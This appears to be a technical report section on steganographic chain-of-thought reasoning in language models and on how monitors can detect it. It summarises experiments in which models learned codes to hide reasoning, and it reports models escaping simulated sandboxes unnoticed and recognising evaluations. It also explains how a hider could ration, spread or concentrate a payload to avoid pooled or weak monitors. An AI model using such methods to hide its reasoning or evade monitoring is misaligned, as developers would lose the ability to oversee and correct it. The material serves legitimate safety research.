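Developers might train on the chain of thought to make it presentable to users, or to try to stop a bad behaviour by penalising any mention of it. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the model needs the penalised words for its reasoning.

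In one experiment, a small model had to work out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips, which is equivalent to the lamp problem. A program penalised the words "heads" and "tails" in the chain of thought. The model learned to write two arbitrary letters instead and kept solving the problem the same way. In a multiplication task, it replaced the penalised symbols with others that meant the same thing, and switched again whenever the experimenters penalised more symbols.

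Skaf and colleagues then tested whether the model was using the letters. They wrote the start of its chain of thought themselves, always giving the same letter as the result of the first flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%. This is roughly what we would expect if the model treated the letter as correct, because a fixed letter is wrong about half the time and every later state depends on it. When they supplied the same opening words without the letter, accuracy stayed at 98%.

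A third experiment used stories about characters with different beliefs and penalised the model for using the characters' names. The model started to use substitutes, even for names that had never appeared in training, so it had learned a general habit of replacing names. This could matter if developers penalise something trivial and the habit spreads to something serious. The experiment did not test whether that happens, and the model never completely stopped using the real names.

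Skaf and colleagues call this steganographic reasoning because they define the term relative to a particular monitor. A chain of thought qualifies if the monitor cannot detect the reasoning and the model needs the words it has written. Their monitor only searched for forbidden strings, but a person who read the coin problem and then the chain of thought would see at once what the two letters meant. Under this report's definitions, the model was doing encoded reasoning, and it did not try to make the text look like it was about something else.

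The square-root law does not protect such a code, because a model that hides nothing would almost never record coin flips with those two letters. A monitor familiar with clean text could therefore detect the code in a single short transcript. The experiments show that training can break the link between words and meanings that monitoring relies on, but not that it can do so without leaving a large trace.

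The post *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, which describes the coin experiment, reports that most attempts failed, either because the model never came across a workable code or because it found another way around the monitor. In the final version of the experiment, one run in three succeeded. The models were small, with 3 billion parameters in the coin and multiplication tasks, and larger ones might explore more successfully.

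### Reading a code from the inside

A developer who finds an unreadable chain of thought can also look at the activations that produced it. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They trained it to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet. The model still answered in ordinary English.

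They gave the model 50 questions that required two intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state where a famous person was born, for example, it had to identify the person and then the state. It named the right person in its enciphered reasoning 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, so the cipher did not stop it from reasoning.

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens, the technique that Brauer and colleagues used on filler tokens. In the later middle layers, the activations most resembled the English word that the model was about to write in cipher, with the best match around layer 58. A small language model then turned the resulting list of words into readable paragraphs, and a larger one compared these with the true reasoning. Fang and Marks reported "substantial accuracy", and the reconstructions improved when they kept only the logit lens's highest-confidence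 words. The method used no knowledge of the cipher.

The square-root law's bound on detection applies only to monitors that examine the text. A code with exactly the same distribution as ordinary text could still leave its meaning in the model's activations, where its length and statistical trace don't affect detection.

However, the test conditions were favourable. Fang and Marks created their training examples by enciphering the model's own English reasoning, so the easiest thing for the model to learn may have been to keep thinking in English and encipher the result in its last layers. They warn that a code that emerged from reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly. ROT-13 is also easy to detect, because the text is obviously not English.

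If a model secretly tracked the state of a lamp while writing a soup recipe, that state would be harder to decode from the model's activations. At each word, the activations would represent both the recipe and the lamp's state, and the logit lens might show only words related to the recipe. Brauer and colleagues recovered most of the intermediate values behind rows of dots, but the dots had no meaning of their own to obscure those values. Nobody seems to have tried the method on a model that had learned steganographic reasoning, though the models that Schulz and colleagues trained would be suitable.

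### Testing for the skill in advance

OpenAI's controllability tests measure a much simpler skill than steganographic reasoning. The tests include more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to write only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words that would naturally come up in solving the problem.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026), the model followed the instruction in only 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI reports results by length because longer chains of thought are harder to control. It concludes that GPT-5.4's better reasoning probably did not make it better at disguising that reasoning.

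Results for a later model are less reassuring. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instruction in 1.3% of chains of thought of about 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. The increase appeared in all five sets of problems. GPT-5.5 had often discussed at length whether to obey, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often either followed the instruction directly or failed with little comment. A smaller model from the same family, GPT-5.6 Terra, showed no increase, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause.

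A model with a low success rate on long texts may still have a fair amount of control. If a model follows the instruction at first and then lapses independently at a constant rate, a rough calculation shows that a 0.4% success rate over 5,000 tokens means one lapse in about 900 tokens on average, and 1.3% means one in about 1,150. Either model could then keep up the required style for several paragraphs. But many failures may come from models that ignore the instruction from the start, in which case the calculation overstates their lapse rate and is little guide to how long they could keep control if they tried.

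In the coin experiment, nobody told the model to change its words, so a low score does not rule out a code learned in training. Conversely, a model that can write entirely in lower case must still learn three of the four jobs before it can reason steganographically.

In December 2026, Shiromani and colleagues proposed a more direct way to find out whether a given model is capable of steganographic reasoning at all, so that developers can judge how far to trust its chain of thought. Their paper, *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, looks at transfer effects, which are changes in performance on one task that come from training on another. Such a test could reveal the skill even if a model fails when asked to use it. The model may fail because it doesn't know the code, refuses the task, or is deliberately holding back. Claude models often refused the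 tasks that Schulz and colleagues set.

Checking any indirect test requires some models known to have the skill and others known to lack it. Until recently, hardly any models were known to have it. There are now a few, but they learned particular codes for particular side tasks, so a test that detects them might miss a model that had developed its own code.

### Skill or capacity?

Schulz and colleagues consider three possible reasons why nobody has observed steganographic reasoning in a production model: training puts little direct pressure on the chain of thought, models have little control over it, and the skill is hard to learn. They do not list a shortage of undetected capacity, and that does not seem to be what stops current models in ordinary prose. The hider in the worked example could make five two-bit hand-offs in 10,000 tokens without much risk, but in the prompting tests on ordinary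 text, the models made no convincing use of even one.

Once a model has the skill, this order can reverse quickly. The models that learned the task hid nine values of the running sum, or about 14 bits, in a single short answer. The hider in the worked example would need about 15,000 choices to hide that much within its budget. An ideal monitor, which knew exactly how an honest model formats its answers, would therefore catch these models almost at once. But Schulz and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, which is not an ideal monitor, rated most of the models' codes as inconspicuous. A skilled model could hide far more from a monitor like that than the square-root law suggests.

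Errors impose a further limit, which also depends on the model's skill. If each hidden step is right 90% of the time, a chain of five steps succeeds 59% of the time. The worked example allows 58 two-bit steps in a million tokens, and a chain of that length succeeds only 0.2% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 56% of the time. A modest improvement in reliability can therefore let a model use capacity that was previously useless. A model could also protect its results from errors by repeating them, but this would use up part of the payload.

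Training could supply the missing skill in several ways. Penalizing certain thoughts gives a model an incentive to encode them, as in the experiments by Skaf and colleagues. Rewarding correct answers may be enough if the model already has a suitable code and a convenient cover, as the larger Qwen model showed. Training on text from other models could be more effective, since finished examples taught several models a skill that reinforcement learning had failed to teach. If one model had learned to reason steganographically, a successor trained on its transcripts might pick up the habit without anyone noticing. This is speculative, but OpenAI found that model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI also calls monitorability a core pillar of the safety cases for its models.

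The existing experiments cannot show how close the leading models are to reasoning inside innocent-looking text. Schulz and colleagues tested those models only by prompting, the weakest of their three methods, and trained only open models. On the knapsack problem, the more capable models succeeded where others failed. The researchers could not afford larger training runs, and they have asked safety teams at leading labs to try the stronger methods on the labs' own models.

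## What does a monitor gain from longer and more numerous transcripts?

The square-root law assumes a monitor that adds up all the statistical evidence in a text. For such a monitor, a thousand transcripts provide as much evidence as one transcript a thousand times as long. But developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and if that model judges text by its meaning, extra text may not help it detect a hidden code at all.

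### The ideal test

The best possible test compares how probable the text would be with a payload and without one:

Λ(x) = ln [P_S(x) / P_C(x)]

The monitor raises an alarm if this log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false alarm rate misses fewer texts with a payload.

If the choices in a text are independent, the monitor can compute Λ by adding a score for each word. In the worked example, the hider replaces 25 of 10,000 choices, which raises the share of "however" from 50% to 50.1%. Each "however" adds ln(0.501/0.5), or about 0.002, and each "but" subtracts about as much. The total averages −0.02 in clean text and +0.02 in text with a payload, with a standard deviation of about 0.2.

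More generally, suppose the relative entropy for the whole text is D nats and each word contributes only a little of it. The two averages are then −D and +D, and the standard deviation is √(2D). If the monitor puts its threshold halfway between the averages, its false alarm and miss rates are both

Q(√(D/2))

where Q(z) is the probability that a quantity with a bell-curve distribution exceeds its average by more than z standard deviations. For D = 0.02 this gives 46% each, which agrees with the earlier sum of about 0.92.

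### Monitors that read for meaning

A language model that looks for suspicious passages does not do this calculation. In the worked example, it would have to know that "however" normally appears 5,000 times and notice that it appears about 5,010 times instead.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested language-model monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns. The experimenters built the transcripts so that no single one contained evidence of which of two classes it belonged to. The monitors were right between 49.6% and 50.3% of the time at every length. No monitor could have beaten chance from a single transcript, because the total variation distance between the two classes was zero at every length.

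The monitors could do better when given a pair of transcripts and a rule, but some of them then did worse on longer sessions. Two of the seven were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-session results predicted this. A developer therefore has to test a monitor on transcripts as long as those it will be used on.

Length helps a monitor when the model reasons openly. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, presumably because they give the model more chances to write something revealing. Giving a weak monitor more computing time also made it better at overseeing a strong agent, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought. OpenAI suggests replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can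 match the larger one's capabilities and is easier to monitor, but it costs more to run.

A developer can combine the two approaches by having one model read the transcripts while a program computes the sum from a trusted model's token probabilities.

### Pooling many transcripts

Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (presented in 2006, published in 2007) describes a scenario in which police seize a computer holding many pictures. A detector for single pictures makes so many mistakes that it will flag some pictures on anybody's computer. The police therefore need to combine the pictures' scores into one verdict on the whole collection, which Ker called pooled steganalysis. Batch steganography is the hider's problem of dividing a payload among many covers.

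Ker compared several ways to pool the scores. The simplest was to count the pictures that scored above zero, and another was to average the scores. A third, the generalised likelihood-ratio test, also estimates how many pictures have a payload and how large it is. Under all three methods, the total undetected payload in N pictures grew only like √N, although for averaging this holds only if extreme scores are rare enough.

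He then tested the methods on 14,000 photographs, in collections of up to 4,000. When the payload was 0.1% of the total capacity, the methods could detect nothing in collections of 100 and were unreliable in collections of 1,000, but their reliability rose rapidly in larger collections.

The same calculation works for transcripts. Suppose each transcript has 10,000 choices and hides about 12 bits at 0.02 nats, as in the worked example. If the transcripts are independent, the total evidence is the sum of the evidence from each one.

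| Transcripts in the pool | Combined payload | Total evidence | False alarm rate and miss rate of the ideal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 bits | 0.02 nats | 46% each |
| 10 | 117 bits | 0.2 nats | 38% each |
| 100 | 1,170 bits | 2 nats | 16% each |
| 1,000 | 11,700 bits | 20 nats | 0.08% each |

To keep the total at 0.02 nats, a hider has to treat the 1,000 transcripts as a single text with 10 million choices. Its combined payload then falls from about 11,700 bits to 0.117√10,000,000, or about 370 bits. That is roughly a third of a bit per transcript, and it requires an average of fewer than one replaced word per transcript.

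Rationing the payload like this would be hard for a language model because it depends on how many transcripts the developer will pool, and a copy of the model starting a new run usually lacks that information. If the hiding is a fixed behavior encoded in the model's weights, the thousandth transcript will have as large a payload as the first, and the evidence will keep growing in proportion to the number of transcripts.

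### Errors in the reference

All this assumes that the monitor has an accurate reference for how an honest model writes. Suppose an honest model uses "however" 50.1% of the time, but the monitor's reference figure is 50%. Clean transcripts then get the same score, on average, as transcripts with a 12-bit payload. The error hardly matters in a single transcript, where it is only 0.02 nats. Over 1,000 transcripts it adds up to 20 nats, and the monitor will almost certainly flag the honest model.

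The monitor could try to avoid this by ignoring any shift of less than 0.1 percentage points. But after 25 transcripts, the random variation in the share of "however" is down to 0.1 points, and pooling more transcripts cannot make the monitor sensitive to smaller shifts. A hider that stays below that threshold can hide 12 bits in every transcript indefinitely, so its total payload grows in proportion to the amount of text. To catch a hider that limits its payload to 370 bits, the monitor would need a reference accurate to about 0.003 points.

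Errors that vary at random from one context to another partly cancel, but systematic errors do not. A new version of the model, a new system prompt or a different mix of tasks could each introduce a systematic error.

Ker found this problem with images. On his main set of clean photographs, the detector overestimated the payload by an average of only 0.018% of capacity, but on some other kinds of picture the error was 0.5% or more. A constant error of 0.5% looks the same as a payload that fills 0.5% of every picture's capacity, so the pooled tests produced many false alarms in a large collection. Training the detector on the right kind of picture removed the error, but the right kind depends on where the pictures come from.

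He saw two other remedies. The monitor can subtract the largest error it considers possible, though it will then miss small payloads. Or it can treat the average score as unknown and look for groups of unusually high scores, but this will miss a payload spread evenly over all the pictures.

### A payload in only a few transcripts

A model may have something to hide in only one run out of a thousand. Suppose it replaces 500 words in that transcript to hide about 234 bits. This adds 200 uses of "however", which is four standard deviations for a single transcript. A monitor that flags every transcript at least four standard deviations above average will catch it half the time, with about a 3% chance of at least one false alarm among 1,000 clean transcripts. A monitor that checks only the total across all 1,000 transcripts will miss it, because the extra 200 words are only about an eighth of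 a standard deviation of that total.

The monitor therefore needs to check both the total and the individual transcripts, and false alarms from every check count toward the same limit. The same problem arises within one long transcript if the hidden bits are all in a short passage.

A single high score is weaker evidence of a hidden payload the more often clean covers produce one. In Ker's experiments, clean pictures received extreme scores much more often than a bell curve would predict, so concentrating a payload was often safer for the hider than spreading it. In his 2010 talk, Ker described the contest as a game with no "pure" solution, meaning that neither side has one fixed strategy it can safely stick to. He also listed good pooling strategies among the things nobody yet knew.

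If the monitor knows how strongly a payload would affect each score, it can do better than a plain sum. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, show that the best pooled test then multiplies each score by the shift a payload would cause in it. For scores that all have the standard deviation σ, the strength of the evidence is

Δ² = (1/σ²) Σ s_i²

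where s_i is the shift in the score of cover i. Because the shifts are squared, a transcript in which a payload would cause ten times the usual shift counts as much as a hundred ordinary ones.

Hiding a payload in some images barely changes the detector's score, and hiders that favoured such images achieved payloads that grew with an exponent of about 0.79 to 0.85 instead of 0.5. When the monitor used a different detector from the one the hider had planned for, the payload generally shrank and its exponent fell, in one case to 0.5. Using a different detector sometimes helped the monitor even when that detector was no better than the one the hider had planned for. This is an argument for AI developers to keep some detectors out of a model's training, so that the model cannot adapt to them.

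### False alarms at scale

A developer that checks a million transcripts a day and accepts false alarms on 5% of clean ones will have to investigate about 50,000 false alarms daily. Ker considered a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 impossible to achieve from a single cover, unless the hiding method was deeply flawed or perhaps the cover was enormous. When a monitor pools evidence across transcripts, meeting a stricter standard takes fairly little extra evidence. The table shows how much evidence the ideal test needs to catch the hider half the time.

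| False alarm rate | Evidence needed | Transcripts needed at 0.02 nats each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.35 nats | 68 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 nats | 239 |
| 0.001% | 9.1 nats | 455 |

Cutting the false alarm rate by a factor of 5,000 takes less than seven times as many transcripts. But these rates apply to one test of one pool of transcripts. If the developer doesn't know when the model hides something, it may sort them by customer, subject and date, and test each group separately. With 10,000 groups, a false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about ten false alarms.

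A pooled alarm is also late and imprecise. It shows that a payload is somewhere in several hundred transcripts, but not which ones contain it. The developer can withdraw the model or investigate it further, but the alarm does not help stop a particular action before it does harm.

### Monitors that alter the text

A paraphraser is an active monitor, which adds noise to the hidden channel and so needs no reference.

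Suppose a paraphraser rechooses four out of five words, picking between "however" and "but" at random. Half of the new choices match the old word, so 40% of all the words change. The receiver in the worked example then gets about 0.01 bits from each replaced word instead of 0.47, and the payload in 10,000 choices falls from 12 bits to about a quarter of a bit. The payload still grows like √n, but with a much smaller constant factor. A perfectly secure hider could still get up to 0.029 bits per choice past this paraphraser, or 290 bits in 10,000 choices. Its payload would be smaller than without paraphrasing but would still grow linearly, in line with the small linear payload that survived in Roger and Greenblatt's tests.

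Li and Craver proved a separate square-root law for active monitors, which applies when the hider has no shared key. Suppose a text encodes a single bit, 1 if "however" outnumbers "but" and 0 otherwise. In 10,000 equally likely choices between the two words, the counts typically differ by about 100, so the monitor can reverse the majority by swapping about 50 words. In a million choices, it has to swap about 500, which is ten times as many words but only 0.05% of the choices, down from 0.5%. The hider could give one word a larger lead, but then the text would look abnormal.

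According to Li and Craver, this is true even for a message of fixed length in a text of any size, and even if the monitor can only add errors at random. They conclude that an active monitor can indefinitely prevent two parties from agreeing on a key over the hidden channel, while adding errors at a rate that approaches zero. This is encouraging for a developer worried about separately trained models inventing a code together. The result does not apply to a model that writes to itself and has something in its weights that serves as a key.

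According to Anwar and colleagues, as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only leading lab that had publicly reported tests to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic paraphrases a model's chains of thought, then trains one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the original wording may have carried something useful, or the paraphraser may have dropped a legitimate step. If the copies do equally well, there may still be a code that survived paraphrasing or that the first copy failed to learn.

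### Comparing readers instead of texts

The steganographic gap measures how much more a text helps readers who have the code than readers who don't. It requires neither a paraphraser nor a distribution of clean text. It assumes that hidden information is meant to be used.

Anwar and colleagues define the gap in terms of usable information, a concept that takes the reader's abilities into account. Encrypting a text does not remove any information in Shannon's sense, but the encrypted text is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. For a given task, the usable information in a text Z is

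I(Z) = U(with Z) − U(without Z)

where U is the best average score the reader can achieve, such as its accuracy. The steganographic gap is the usable information for the receiver, who may know the code, minus that for the sentinel, a trusted model that does not:

Δ_steg = I_rec(Z) − I_sen(Z)

Dividing by I_rec gives a normalised gap. It is 0 if the text helps both readers equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

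For a chain of thought, the receiver is the model that wrote it. The developer gives both models a question and tells them to answer immediately, first without the chain of thought and then with it. The question can differ from the one the model was working on. After a programming task, for example, the developer could test whether the chain of thought helps either model find a way around the safety checks.

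In the first experiment, the receiver saw the original chains of thought and the sentinel saw copies with some words in ROT-13. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when no words were in cipher to 1 when all of them were. A second experiment used models that had learned code words for the two sides of a coin. One model used four code words, and its chains of thought raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points. They raised the accuracy of a model that had learned only two of the words by 37 points, a normalised gap of 0.29. The gap was 0.92 for a sentinel that had learned none of them.

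In a third experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher about programs with a secret trigger, then tested which models could recover the trigger from the chain of thought. The gap widened as the number of training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family behave similarly and can partly decode each other's ciphers. A model closely related to the suspected one may therefore be a poor sentinel.

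The result also depends on the question. The gap was close to zero for mathematics problems because ROT-13 leaves digits unchanged, so the sentinel could still solve them using the enciphered chains of thought. The gap was large when the question was whether the text mentioned being in a test.

When the sentinel had more time to reason, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. A paraphraser trained to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers almost eliminated it by making the text more useful to the sentinel, whereas ordinary paraphrasing may just destroy information.

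One experiment was meant to produce no gap. A model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone if the applicant was English and a positive one if Welsh, and then to decide on the loan from its own summary. An untrained model predicted the decision from the summary just as accurately, 88% of the time. The tone conveyed a biased decision, but any reader could detect it, so it was not steganography by this definition. In an earlier version of the experiment by other researchers, the model at first used a similarly public code, but switched to a private one after much more training.

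### Why this can work without a statistical trace

Perfect security guarantees only that the text by itself has the same distribution as clean text. The text and the payload are still related, and the receiver's answers can reveal the relationship. Suppose a model knows from its instructions whether a lamp is on, and hides this one bit in a perfectly secure text. No test of the text alone can detect it. But the developer can take away the instructions, show the model its own text and ask whether the lamp is on. If the model is right for all 20 of 20 different texts, while the sentinel is right about half the time, the model is unlikely to be guessing, because 20 guesses would all be right only about one time in a million.

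The steganographic gap does not depend on the length of the text, and a single decisive bit is enough to produce one. It therefore complements pooled tests, which are weakest against very small payloads.

So far this advantage is theoretical, because the codes in these experiments were ciphers, code words and changes of tone, none of them perfectly secure. The method also has several weaknesses that Anwar and colleagues acknowledge:

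- The developer has to ask about the right thing. A payload that is irrelevant to the question leaves no gap, so they recommend a whole set of questions based on specific threats.
- The receiver can deliberately do badly. To avoid suspicion it would have to match the sentinel's performance, and the developer can make this harder by keeping the sentinel secret or using several.
- A model might act on the hidden information only after the test is over.
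- A gap can simply mean that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver. If it persists with stronger sentinels, it is better evidence of a code.

### What AISI found in December 2026

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December 2026, reports on the institute's tests of models before their release. AISI's introduction to the subject, *Technical primer* (2026), defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Hidden bits are only one threat to monitorability, and the reported findings mostly concern other threats. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures.

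The sharpest change is in how much reasoning models can do without writing it down. GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without writing any steps. Earlier models could do this only for problems that would take up to about 6 minutes. Because this reasoning isn't written down, the transcript contains no payload for a test to detect.

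Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, but they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, so longer chains of thought favour the monitor in this respect. AISI tested only explicit instructions and reported no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use.

Another test used a monitor that saw only the agent's actions. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. DERWENT, a newer model that AISI identifies only by this code name, did so in 32%. The figure for Mythos 5.2 excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused and comes from a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated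 actions.

Models are also increasingly aware of being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. This matters for the steganographic gap because a model that recognises a test can hold back. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they were aware of a monitor, which leaves any monitor less text to analyse.

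AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.
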